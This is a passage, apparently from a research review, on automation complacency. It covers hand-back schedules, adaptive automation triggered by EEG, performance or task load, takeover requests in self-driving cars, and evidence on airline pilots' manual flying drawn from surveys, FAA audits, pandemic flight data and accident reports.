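In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Farrell and Lewandowsky simulated an operator with a network of simple connected units that learns by strengthening or weakening its connections. The model reproduced the decline in monitoring under automation, the advantage of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity and the recovery after a hand-back. This suggests that a single learning process could produce all four effects.

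Reproducing known results is a fairly easy test for a model, because its designers can adjust it until it fits. Predicting the outcome of a new experiment would be harder, and Jones's dissertation, published seven years later, offers such a test. If the model can produce a carry-over effect after ten minutes of manual control but none after five, it would be much more credible and could help researchers choose which intervals to try next.

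Researchers could also test the explanations by giving people different kinds of break. One group might watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes, another might rest, and a third might learn how many faults the computer had missed. The original experiments had no resting group, so the benefit could have come from any interruption. If rest worked just as well, there would be no need to return the task to the person.

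*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) starts to provide the kind of measurements this would require. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task and regularly rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, they had to resolve it themselves, and those who had been using a lower degree of automation were faster. This agrees with the routine-failure trade-off, but the experiment compared degrees of automation, not hand-back periods.

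### The cost of handing back

Returning a task to a person also has drawbacks, and the switch itself can disrupt performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people alternated between ten minutes of automation and longer periods of manual work. But in an experiment that Hilburn and colleagues describe in Morrison's report, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic three to ten times in 20 minutes, and participants performed worse when there were more switches. In half the sessions, participants chose when to switch on the automation, so some may have switched more because they were already struggling. The analysis was also preliminary. Still, the result is a reason not to keep shortening the interval between hand-backs to prevent their benefit from fading.

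A larger cost arises if the person does the job less well than the automation does. Suppose that the computer catches a share *r* of all faults and the person catches a share *d* of the rest. The share that nobody catches is then

(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*).

If a computer catches 87.5 per cent of faults and a person notices 30 per cent of those it misses, nearly 9 per cent of all faults go undetected. If a hand-back raises the proportion the person notices to 60 per cent, 5 per cent go undetected. During the hand-back, however, the person monitors the gauges without the computer and misses about 25 per cent of faults.

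The table below applies these figures to a repeating schedule of ten minutes of manual monitoring followed by twenty of automation, the same spacing as between the two hand-backs in the 1993 experiment. This illustration is optimistic because it assumes that the person catches 60 per cent of the computer's misses throughout the twenty minutes.

| Faults the computer catches | Faults nobody catches, automation always on | Faults nobody catches, 10 manual minutes in every 30 |
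|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | 31% | 20% |
| 87.5% | 9% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

On these assumptions, the schedule reduces undetected faults only if the computer catches less than about 81 per cent of them. With better automation, people miss more faults during the manual periods than the extra ones they catch afterwards. An airliner's systems are far more reliable than that, and a ten-hour flight on this schedule would include more than three hours of manual monitoring.

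People's detection rates would also change, because participants in these experiments met a failure every few minutes. Someone who meets one every few years is likely to notice less than 30 per cent of failures. No experiment has shown how a hand-back would affect that person. A very large improvement in a very low detection rate might justify some manual time, particularly if the faults the automation misses are the most dangerous ones.

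A designer could avoid much of the downside of a hand-back by leaving the computer running in the background. The person would watch the gauges and respond to faults, and the computer would step in only after several seconds without a response. It would also record how many faults the person missed, which would give an employer a regular measure of vigilance. But people who know about the backup may rely on it and monitor as poorly during the hand-back as they did before.

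## Experiments on automation that adjusts to the operator

Adaptive automation shifts work only in response to a measurement, not on a schedule as hand-back periods do. In laboratory experiments it has usually lowered workload and often improved routine performance. Researchers have seldom tested whether it helps people take over after a failure, and they have hardly studied its effect on skills.

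### The control loop

An adaptive system repeatedly measures something about the operator or the task, such as recent errors, the number of targets on a screen or brain activity, and compares the result with a threshold the designer chose. If the result has crossed the threshold, the system shifts a task between person and machine and signals the change. It then waits for the shift to take effect before measuring again.

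When an operator performs poorly, adaptive automation can either take over more of the work or hand some back. In a 2011 experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, described in O'Hara and Higgins's review, people supervising simulated drones got more automation when their performance fell. Parasuraman and colleagues instead handed the engine gauges back to people who were monitoring poorly. Both rules are sensible, because people may do badly when they are overloaded or when they are not paying attention. A designer cannot tell which from an error count alone, so one who relies on it has to know in advance which problem is more likely.

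### NASA's brain-signal system

The electroencephalogram (EEG) offers a more direct measure of attention. It records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a computer then works out the strength of the signal in different frequency bands. Power in the beta band (13 to 22 cycles a second) tends to rise when people are alert. Power in the slower alpha (8 to 13) and theta (4 to 8) bands tends to rise when their attention lapses. In a NASA study, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) compared several ways of combining the bands. They found that this engagement index best reflected a person's involvement in a task:

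engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power).

If all three bands have a power of 30 units, the index is 0.5. If alpha and theta then rise to 45 units each, it falls to 0.33.

*Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995), a report for NASA, describes the loop in detail. Participants used the same simplified cockpit as in the hand-back experiments, but the computer did every task except tracking, which switched between the computer and the participant. Every two seconds the computer updated the index, averaged over 40 seconds. If the index was falling, the participant had to do the tracking, and if it was rising, the computer did it while the participant only watched.

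This rule is a form of negative feedback, in which a system opposes any change, as a thermostat does. People whose attention is drifting get a job that needs constant action, which should re-engage them, and people who are becoming more engaged get a rest. Pope and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, positive feedback, which takes work away from people who are losing interest and so would leave them even less to hold their attention. They reasoned that if an index really measured engagement, the loop should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback.

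Because Pope and colleagues had tested only six people, Freeman repeated the experiment with 36 students, 12 for each of three versions of the index. The students did three 16-minute trials, in which the two rules alternated every four minutes. With the index that Pope and colleagues preferred, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control more often under negative feedback, as they had predicted. The other two versions showed no consistent pattern. Freeman had tracking scores for only 18 of the students. Their average error was 8 per cent lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive feedback (12.03).

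This is weak evidence that the loop is useful. No designer would choose positive feedback, because it pushes people towards the extremes, so doing better than positive feedback does not show that the loop works better than ordinary automation. Tracking also improved by a similar amount with each index, although only one index had produced the expected switching. However, Freeman could have missed a difference, with six people for each index.

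Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) made a fairer comparison in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, randomly assigning 36 people to three groups. In the first, each person's own EEG controlled the switching. In the second, called a yoked group, each person got the same sequence of switches as a partner in the first group, so the switches did not depend on their own brain activity. The third group got random switches. The first group had significantly lower tracking error and reported less workload than either of the others. This suggests that the timing of the switches matters, not just the variety they bring.

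Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, found no such advantage when participants also had to manage fuel and watch for failures of an automated gauge monitor. The researchers analysed results from 36 students, half with brain-driven switching and half yoked. The two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management or workload. The brain-driven group noticed 87 per cent of the gauge monitor's failures and the yoked group 77 per cent, but with so few people a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

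The experiment did produce one favourable result. Students whose questionnaire answers suggested that they readily trusted automation recalled less of what the displays had shown, but only in the yoked group. This fitted the researchers' prediction that the brain-driven system would help such people most. However, it was one significant result among many tests, and remembering what a display showed does not mean that a person would act on it.

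### Comparing triggers

Many designers have used triggers that need no electrodes, such as the operator's performance. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) tested performance triggers on 17 students, who kept two water tanks within limits, clicked on a bar when it turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. The computer could take over only the gauges. In some sessions the students decided when it did so. In others it took over when they let the water stray too far. Under a stricter rule, it also took over when they became slow or inaccurate at the other tasks.

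Students averaged 1,714 points when they decided for themselves, and 1,367 when the computer took over under the stricter rule and they chose when to take the gauges back. But they earned no points for gauges that the computer reset. After Montgomery added an estimate of the points for those gauges, the averages were 1,872 and 1,869. The trigger moved work from the students to the computer but did not improve their combined score.

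A secondary-task trigger relies on the idea that people do a less important job well only if they have attention to spare. Kaber and colleagues (2005) had students clear simulated aircraft to land and watch a gauge when they had time. If their gauge monitoring fell below a set level, the computer automated one part of the air traffic task, and when their monitoring recovered, they went back to doing everything by hand. O'Hara and Higgins report that performance was better when the computer gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. This suits designers who want people to keep their cognitive skills, because the parts that gained most from automation require the least judgement.

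Taylor and colleagues found in 2013 that the kind of help also has to suit the task. Students in their study drove a simulated ground robot while looking for threats and for changes on a map. Adaptive automation worked better than static automation when it helped with whatever was demanding at the time, but it was much less useful and sometimes increased workload when it helped with something else.

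Task load, such as the number of vehicles an operator is supervising, is easier to measure than the operator's state. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) gave students automated help only when they had many unmanned vehicles to control. The students detected no more targets than with static automation or no automation, but they reported less workload and had better situation awareness. However, this kind of trigger gives no help to a tired operator with few vehicles.

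Wilson and Russell (2007) combined brain, heart and eye signals to decide when people controlling four simulated drones needed help. This help improved performance by 50 per cent compared with no help at all, the most impressive figure for any trigger. But O'Hara and Higgins point out that help that didn't adjust to the operator might have done just as much.

The simplest trigger for automation is a command from the operator. In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let students press a key to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. Each student had a partner who got the same breaks at the same times without asking. The students with the key managed fuel significantly less well and rated their workload at 73 out of 100, compared with 61 for their partners. They had to watch their own performance and decide when they needed help, which was in effect an extra task. Most of them used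 the automation for only about 7 per cent of the time.

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) found more support for letting operators choose. Their students performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level of automation than when a performance trigger set it, although they too reported more workload when choosing. The two experiments are compatible if choosing takes effort but an unexpected change is worse. Bailey's yoked students also faced unexpected changes, but each change to automatic gave them a rest.

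| Trigger | Experiment | Compared with | Result | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Montgomery | Participants choosing when to automate | Equal scores after credit for the computer's work | Routine performance |
| Secondary task | Kaber and colleagues | Automating different parts of the task | Most benefit for gathering information and carrying out actions | Routine performance |
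| Task load | De Visser and Parasuraman | Static automation and none | Same detection of targets, less workload | Routine performance and workload |
| Brain, heart and eye signals | Wilson and Russell | No help | 50% better performance | Routine performance |
| Brain signal | Bailey and colleagues | Same switches, unrelated to own brain activity | 87% of failures noticed against 77%, not significant | Noticing failures, routine performance and workload |
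| Operator command | Bailey and colleagues | Same switches, without the choice | 89% of failures noticed against 82%, not significant; more workload | Noticing failures, routine performance and workload |

### The cost of switching

Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that students supervising a simulated ground robot benefited from more automation at any level of task load. But the switching that came with adaptive automation harmed their performance when the load was high. The researchers thought the changes distracted people who were already very busy. This is a problem for adaptive automation, which is supposed to take on more of the work when the load is high.

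Di Nocera and colleagues (2007) used the video game Tetris to study the effect of a single switch between manual and automatic modes. In automatic mode, the computer showed players where the falling block would land. Switching this help on or off disrupted their play. When the game was hard, players did better after the help was switched on than after it was switched off, and when the game was easy the pattern reversed. The switches followed a fixed schedule, so changes timed to suit the player might be less disruptive.

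People can also lose track of which tasks the computer is handling. Montgomery counted how often students tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling. They did so on 1.4 per cent of screen updates when they had switched the automation on themselves, about 6 per cent when the computer had switched it on, and about 9 per cent when the computer controlled switching in both directions. These unnecessary key presses did no damage in the game, but the opposite mistake, ignoring a task that the computer has just handed back, could be far more serious.

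Another problem is that the task may change hands repeatedly when a measurement hovers around the threshold. O'Hara and Higgins compare this to a "chattering" alarm, which goes on and off as a reading drifts across its limit. Brain signals can change quickly, and the NASA loop switches often even when it is working as intended. In Bailey's first experiment, the average spell of automatic tracking lasted ten seconds. No airline would accept an autopilot that engaged and disengaged several times a minute, though such switching may be tolerable when the task is tracking a moving circle with a joystick.

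Taylor and colleagues proposed a short delay before each switch, so that the system responds only to changes that last. Montgomery tested a similar rule on 18 students. Either the computer switched or it prompted the student to do so. The switch came as soon as performance crossed the threshold, or only if performance kept getting worse for two more screen updates. Waiting raised the average score from 1,377 to 1,577 points and seemed to reduce confusion about who was doing what, but it slightly worsened performance on the gauges. Some of the gain probably came from the scoring, which again favoured students who used less automation.

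A delay has to be long enough to collect new data. Freeman's system averaged the index over 40 seconds and updated it every two seconds, so each reading shared 38 seconds of data with the one before. Waiting for a second reading would therefore have added little new evidence. Waiting half a minute would add more, but would make the system slow to respond to someone whose attention had suddenly lapsed.

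An adaptive system could avoid switching back and forth repeatedly by giving help when performance falls below one level and removing it only after performance has risen well above that level. Engineers often use a similar gap to stop an alarm from repeatedly turning on and off. Designers could also set a minimum time between switches, but O'Hara and Higgins found no research on how long it should be. Alternatively, the computer could recommend a change and leave the person to make it. Montgomery's students made fewer mistakes about who was in charge this way than when the computer took over by itself.

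Nuclear designers have so far avoided most of these problems by letting the operator decide when the automation changes. The adaptive systems that O'Hara and Higgins found in the industry all changed only on the operator's command, and they thought other triggers were unlikely in the near term. The reactor developer NuScale also planned for operators to occasionally do some normally automated tasks by hand to maintain their skills.

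### Evidence on failures and skills

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improved task performance, with exceptions that the research could not explain, and that its effects on workload and situation awareness were mixed. They found only one direct test of how it affects people's handling of automation failures, the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Several of the other favourable experiments compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so they could not show whether the benefit came from the adapting or from having any automation at all.

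Two more experiments measured how well people handled automation failures, and neither found a significant improvement. Bailey and colleagues measured how many failures people noticed, but O'Hara and Higgins do not mention the experiment in their discussion of failures. The test was indirect because the failures occurred in the gauge monitor and the adaptation in the tracking, so it shows at most whether adapting one task leaves people more attention for another. The review covers the other experiment, by Shaw and colleagues (2010), under normal operations. Students who could choose between levels of automation tracked more targets with their simulated drones than students working by hand, but they were not significantly faster at dealing with an unexpected event that the automation could not handle.

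A newer meta-analysis is more positive. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies published since 2000 and expressed the benefits in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a benefit of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would do better than a randomly chosen person without it about 58 per cent of the time. This figure does not measure takeover alone, because Johnson's safety category combines responses to failures with scores for situation awareness, which can improve without people getting better at taking over. Some studies compared adaptive automation with static automation and others compared it with manual work,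 so the averages also have the weakness that O'Hara and Higgins identified. The averages are hard to check because Johnson does not list the 35 studies.

Johnson found that triggers based on the operator's state helped most, triggers based on events helped less, and triggers based on performance helped least and least consistently. People may resent a machine that steps in after every small mistake. O'Hara and Higgins had thought the evidence too thin to recommend one kind of trigger over another. Bailey's null result with brain signals is a reason to treat Johnson's ranking cautiously.

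The evidence on skills is much thinner. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured long-term retention. In two, people did the task by hand after using the automation. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive and static automation, and the other suggested a slight decline among people whose adaptive automation had done critical parts of the task for them. The studies do not support Johnson's conclusion that well-designed adaptive automation safeguards skills.

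Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 studies in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* and found that the benefits of adaptive automation depended heavily on context. Citing a 2013 paper by Sauer and colleagues, they also reported that automation under the operator's control helps people retain manual skills. This is plausible because people who can choose how much automation to use tend to use little, as Bailey's students did, and so get more practice. But confirming it would require testing people's skills after months of use, and Johnson's search found no such test.

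Two experiments published in 2025 did measure manual takeover, but their automation did not adapt. The air traffic control study by Griffiths and colleagues compared fixed degrees of automation. *When automation fails*, by Stasch and Mack, had 48 people work in a simulated cockpit where the automatic tracking sometimes failed half the time, and measured tracking error in the first two seconds after each person took over. People made smaller errors when told to put tracking first than when told to treat every task equally, but they did worse on the other tasks. The improvement in tracking was slight, as both average errors round to 0.07.

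Stasch and Mack suggest that an adaptive system could use eye movements to take into account how people are dividing their attention. It might then avoid handing over the tracking task while someone is busy with the radio. Testing this would require an experiment in which the automation both adapts and fails.

### Asking drivers to monitor before a takeover

A simpler form of adaptation, used in cars, has the driver go back to watching the road but not to steering or braking. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested it on 41 people in a driving simulator and analysed results from 38. The drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself through a town. Pedestrians stepped out at two of the five zebra crossings on each of the main drives, and the driver had to brake.

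On one drive, the car gave only a takeover request, five seconds before it would hit the pedestrians. On another, it also gave an earlier request to monitor the road. This came 12 seconds before every crossing, whether or not anyone was there, because it was triggered by the car's position. A real car could get its position from satellite navigation and a detailed map, so the request could come before its sensors had detected anyone.

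| Measure | Takeover request only | Monitoring request first |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes already on the road at the takeover request | 15 of 67 events | 61 of 68 events |
| Average time from takeover request to braking | 2.30 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| Average workload rating | 26.5% | 20.6% |

The car was travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, so braking 0.44 seconds sooner meant it began to slow about six metres earlier. Drivers braked unnecessarily at only one of 114 crossings where nobody was there. Thirty-one of the 38 drivers preferred the system with monitoring requests.

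The result contrasts with the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which ten minutes of manual driving brought no measurable benefit ten minutes later. The effect of a monitoring request does not need to last, because the request comes seconds before the driver may have to act. But it can help only with hazards in predictable places. Pedestrians also appeared at 40 per cent of the crossings on the main drives. On real roads, most requests would not be followed by a hazard, and drivers might learn to ignore them.

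On a final drive, drivers received a request to monitor the road but no takeover request when pedestrians stepped out, as might happen if the car's sensors missed them. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and they said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. The other drivers braked after an average of 2.37 seconds, compared with 1.82 seconds the second time they had received both requests.

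Three failures in 38 is a rate of about 8 per cent, but with so few drivers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 21 per cent. The rate also comes from drivers who had just learned, over about half an hour, that a takeover request always came when they needed to brake. Lu and colleagues suggested varying how often a takeover request follows a monitoring request, to see whether drivers would rely less on takeover requests.

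## How much pilots practise in service: surveys, flight data, audits and accidents

An airline pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly by hand, within limits that the airline sets, without waiting for an adaptive system to hand back the task. Most pilots appear to do this for only a few minutes per flight, and about half of those who answered a large international survey said they never fly an approach on raw data. The FAA has encouraged more manual flying since 2013 but does not appear to have published figures on whether pilots now do more of it.

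### Minutes per flight

Flight recorders provide the most direct evidence of how much pilots fly manually. RASG-PA reports that pilots at three large airlines did so for an average of less than five minutes per flight. It does not name the airlines or say how many flights it counted, which aircraft they used or how it defined manual flying. The definition matters because hand flying with the flight director and automatic thrust on gives much less practice than raw-data flying.

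FAA officials have estimated that pilots use automation for 90 per cent of flight time, but said that no industry-wide analysis supported this, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight* (2016), an audit by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. The estimate fits the five-minute figure only on flights of about 50 minutes. On a ten-hour flight, it would mean an hour of hand flying, which is hard to believe because crews normally have to use the autopilot at cruising levels.

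A few minutes of hand flying per flight adds up to much more practice for short-haul pilots than for long-haul pilots. Haslbeck and colleagues tested short-haul pilots who made about 16 landings a month and long-haul pilots who made about three. At five minutes per flight, the short-haul pilots would get about 80 minutes of hand flying a month and the long-haul pilots about 15. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different airlines and assumes that the pilot who lands also did the take-off. Automatic take-off, if airlines adopt it, would remove part of this practice.

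### What pilots told IATA

The largest survey on the subject is the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. IATA sent 42 questions to more than 8,000 people in the industry and received replies from 5,650 pilots, 56 per cent of them captains. Many pilots skipped questions, and only 3,778 described their recent manual flying. Those most interested in the subject may have been more likely to keep answering.

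In IATA's survey, 36 per cent of pilots said that their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limitations. The share was 57 per cent in Europe and 13 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa, which supplied about a quarter of the replies. Without that region, the figure would rise to 44 per cent, so 36 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the world's pilots. Because IATA counted pilots rather than airlines, a few large employers could also account for much of a region's result.

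IATA asked what share of their approaches pilots flew with limited automation. Many said none:

| Switched off during the approach | Pilots who answered | Said they flew no approaches this way |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 3,276 | 19% |
| Autopilot and automatic thrust | 3,155 | 44% |
| Autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director | 3,113 | 53% |

The answers about the autopilot alone are hard to interpret, because 614 pilots said they flew no approaches without it and 526 said they flew all their approaches without it. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot at some point before landing, so some probably counted any approach that ended manually and others counted only those they flew by hand throughout. The figure for raw data is less ambiguous, because a pilot has to decide to switch off the flight director.

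Hand flying at high altitude was rarer still. Only 168 of the 3,778 pilots, or 4 per cent, reported recently hand flying in the cruise, where the crew of flight 447 had to take over. Most had flown approaches by hand. RASG-PA later gave much lower figures for Latin America and the Caribbean, such as 22 per cent for approaches. These figures understate how many pilots had hand-flown an approach, because pilots could choose several answers and RASG-PA's percentages match shares of all the answers chosen, not of the pilots.

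Thirty-seven per cent of pilots said they had at some time been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot, for reasons including fatigue, bad weather, busy airspace, company policy and lack of confidence. If they lost track of the situation with the autopilot on, 79 per cent would leave the automation engaged until they had recovered, nearly all of them to reduce their workload. This is sensible while the autopilot works, because it gives the crew time to think, but if the autopilot disconnects, the crew has to fly while working out what is happening.

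Some pilots feared punishment. One wrote that their airline used flight data to punish people, so everyone kept the autopilot on from 200 feet after take-off until 500 feet on the approach to landing. Such a policy can also make flight data misleading, because pilots who hardly ever fly by hand will have few recorded manual-flying errors, however poorly they would cope in a real takeover.

IATA concluded that the survey confirmed a decline in many pilots' manual skills. IATA did not test anyone, however, so the survey is better evidence that pilots believe their skills have declined. In a 1998 report by Australia's accident investigators, cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43 per cent of pilots already said their manual skills had declined since they began flying more automated aircraft. Gillen's simulator tests suggest that pilots may overrate their skills, so opinion surveys could understate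 the decline as well as overstate it.

According to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*, 92 per cent of respondents to the IATA survey wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight. This agrees with the experiments in which pilots handled familiar failures well except when the failures came as a surprise.

### What airlines know about their pilots

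A newer survey asked airlines instead of pilots. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press article, describes a consultancy's survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Thirty per cent admitted they knew little about how well their pilots could fly manually. All the European airlines said they did know, and that they provided manual practice in simulators and in service. With so few airlines, these percentages are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, and managers may describe their own training favourably.

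Sunjoo Advani, the consultancy's president, also presented flight data from one airline outside Europe. After disconnecting the autopilot on approach, 25 to 30 per cent of its pilots used a significant amount of rudder. The landings that followed did not necessarily count as bad, so an airline that looked only at landings could have missed the poor technique. The article does not say how much manual practice these pilots had, or whether their technique had ever been better.

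Much of the rest is Advani's opinion, including that practice in service builds a confidence that simulators cannot easily provide. Advani reported that a senior instructor had struggled to fly straight and level with the aircraft in a more basic control mode, but one anecdote does not show how common the problem is. The airlines were divided on compulsory practice in service, and Advani was sceptical of it. The consultancy planned an anonymous survey for 2026, which might encourage more candid answers.

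### Whether the FAA's advice changed anything

The 2016 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, requested by members of Congress, examined how well the FAA oversaw pilots' training in automation. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and the FAA offices that supervised them. They found that the FAA had not determined whether its 2013 alert had led airlines to offer more manual flying.

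Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, so most could not have told the FAA. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, although its senior managers said that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. That policy appears to follow the FAA's advice to hand-fly when conditions are suitable, but it gives pilots almost no practice.

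The auditors could not establish that simulator training made up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly manually, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted tests for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of a mistake. Only five of 19 simulator training plans mentioned monitoring.

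Meanwhile, changes in air traffic control were reducing pilots' opportunities to fly by hand. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that use automated systems to follow precise routes. Between 2010 and 2013, seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased the number of such arrival procedures in use. An airline's pilots could therefore fly less by hand even if its policy on manual flying stayed the same.

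The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures for training and evaluating pilots' monitoring, and develop standards for deciding whether pilots had enough training opportunities to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed only partly with the first recommendation, promising guidance on monitoring duties by the end of January 2017 but rejecting metrics as the basis for training. It accepted the second and said its 2013 training rule already met it by requiring exercises such as manually flown arrivals and recovery from stalls.

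The auditors left both recommendations "open and unresolved" because the FAA had not explained how it knew that these exercises would be enough. Three years later, in *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, Scovel (2019), the department's inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken steps to emphasise manual flying and monitoring, as the audit had recommended. He noted that airlines had had to comply with the new training rule by 12 March 2019, but did not say whether the recommendations had been formally closed. The auditors had also asked for more than emphasis. They wanted a standard for judging whether pilots practised these skills enough.

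The FAA then planned to survey airlines about what they had done in response to its second alert, issued in 2017. *Supporting Statement A*, the FAA's justification for the survey, notes that only 224 of the pilots in the IATA survey came from North America. The FAA expected 972 people to respond, 324 to each of three questionnaires. These were for managers of operations, safety and training at airlines or at air taxi companies with at least three jets.

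MITRE, the research organisation that was to run the survey, drafted questions about which of the FAA's recommendations each company had adopted and what data it had used to judge whether the changes worked. The answers could have identified airlines that had compared their pilots' flying before and after a policy change. Such comparisons would be much better evidence than another survey of opinions. However, managers can describe a policy more reliably than they can say how often pilots use it.

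In *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*, dated 13 January 2022, the FAA asked the White House budget office to approve a survey of how airlines had responded to its 2017 alert. The FAA promised a summary about six months after it finished collecting answers, but no results appear to have been published. It also intended to use the results in its advisory circular on flightpath management, which it issued in November 2022. It therefore remains unclear whether airlines acted on the alert.

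### When airlines stopped flying

The COVID-19 pandemic created a natural experiment by sharply reducing how much pilots flew. *Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety based on occurrences captured (2022)* used flight data from one international airline before and during the pandemic. Its software recorded a deviation whenever a measurement, such as speed or pitch, crossed a set threshold. Dividing these deviations by the number of flights gives the last column:

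| Period | Flights | Deviations | Deviations per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to January 2020 | 82,819 | 2,915 | 352 |
| February to September 2020 | 26,128 | 1,328 | 508 |
| October 2020 to May 2021 | 14,193 | 518 | 365 |

The rate rose by 44 per cent when the amount of flying first fell sharply. With this many flights, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Deviations that can lead to an aeroplane running off the runway rose somewhat more, from 164 to 255 per 10,000 flights. One would expect this if pilots were out of practice, because landing depends heavily on manual skill.

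But the overall rate then fell almost to its old level, although the airline was flying even less. The small difference between the first and last periods could easily be due to chance. If lack of flying were the only cause, the last period should have been the worst. Pilots may have adjusted or received more training, or the airline may have shared the remaining flights among fewer of them. The researchers did not track individual pilots, so they could not compare those who had just returned from a long break with those who had kept flying. They also did not compare refresher programmes.

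Other things changed at the same time. Crews had to follow new health procedures, and some worked longer duties. The three periods covered different seasons, and the researchers did not account for the weather. The mix of aircraft may also have changed, and each type had its own thresholds for a deviation.

The statistical tests do not resolve these problems. The researchers tested whether the mix of deviations differed between periods, not whether the overall rate had risen. They also treated rates per 10,000 flights as counts, which turned 4,761 deviations into 1,225 and makes the significance levels hard to interpret.

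They also reported that short-haul deviations rose early and then fell back, while long-haul deviations rose later. But they seem to have divided each fleet's deviations by the whole airline's flights. If long-haul flights made up a larger share of the total in the last period, the long-haul rate would have risen even if those pilots flew as well as before.

The data do show why an airline should not rely on pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots filed a safety report after 53 per cent of deviations linked to a possible mid-air collision, but after only 4 per cent of those linked to running off the runway. Some may not have known they had exceeded a limit, and others may have thought the deviation too minor to report.

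The researchers also mention that pilots who fly several types of aircraft may revert to the wrong aircraft's procedures when they are busy, particularly if they are out of practice. This could be a drawback to the suggestion in *Flying the Needles* that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, fly more than one type or move between long and short routes more often.

Accident statistics from the pandemic are even less informative. IATA found that manual handling was the most common factor among flight crews' errors in accidents in 2020, but warned that the fall in flights, with international passenger demand down by 75.6 per cent, had distorted the statistics. Pilots also lost practice at everything else, including monitoring, planning and talking to controllers, so the pandemic is evidence about the effects of not flying rather than of flying regularly with the autopilot on.

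### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Accident investigators can examine a failed takeover in far more detail than a survey or a count of deviations allows. After the crash of flight 447, the BEA recommended compulsory, regular exercises in handling stalls manually, including at high altitude. This addressed a specific gap in the copilots' training that a few more hand-flown landings would not have filled.

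Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew did not properly understand the automation, let the speed fall because they monitored it poorly, and failed to abandon the approach correctly. RASG-PA instead emphasises the pilots' lack of proficiency in manual flight, which it says the NTSB included among the contributing factors. The NTSB recommended that Asiana allow more manual flying in training and in service.

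Both accounts of the Asiana crash can be right. A pilot who often sets thrust by hand may get into the habit of checking the speed, and so be more likely to notice it falling. A pilot who understood the automatic thrust better might also have prevented the accident, without any extra hand flying. Investigators can identify several things that went wrong, but they cannot test whether changing only one of them would have prevented the crash.

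Accident reports also leave out the crews who took over successfully. Ten failed takeovers would be alarming if crews had needed to take over 100 times, but much less so if they had needed to 100,000 times. To tell whether practice made the difference, investigators would need to know how much the successful crews had practised. If those crews had flown by hand just as rarely, lack of practice would be a less convincing explanation for the failures.

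Larger collections of accidents have the same problem. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major US airline accidents, selected because the flight crew was involved, and found monitoring errors in 31. Monitoring is an obvious subject for training, but crews also make monitoring errors on flights that end safely. Without knowing how often they do, nobody can work out how much such an error raises the risk of an accident.

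After describing the Asiana crash, RASG-PA cautions that a single extreme event may not indicate a correlation between lack of practice and accidents, and cites the simulator tests for support. Airlines could supply some of the missing evidence on this link from their own flight recorders. They could count unexpected autopilot disconnections and check how well each crew flew afterwards, including the many crews who landed without incident.

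## Clinicians and programmers who work with AI

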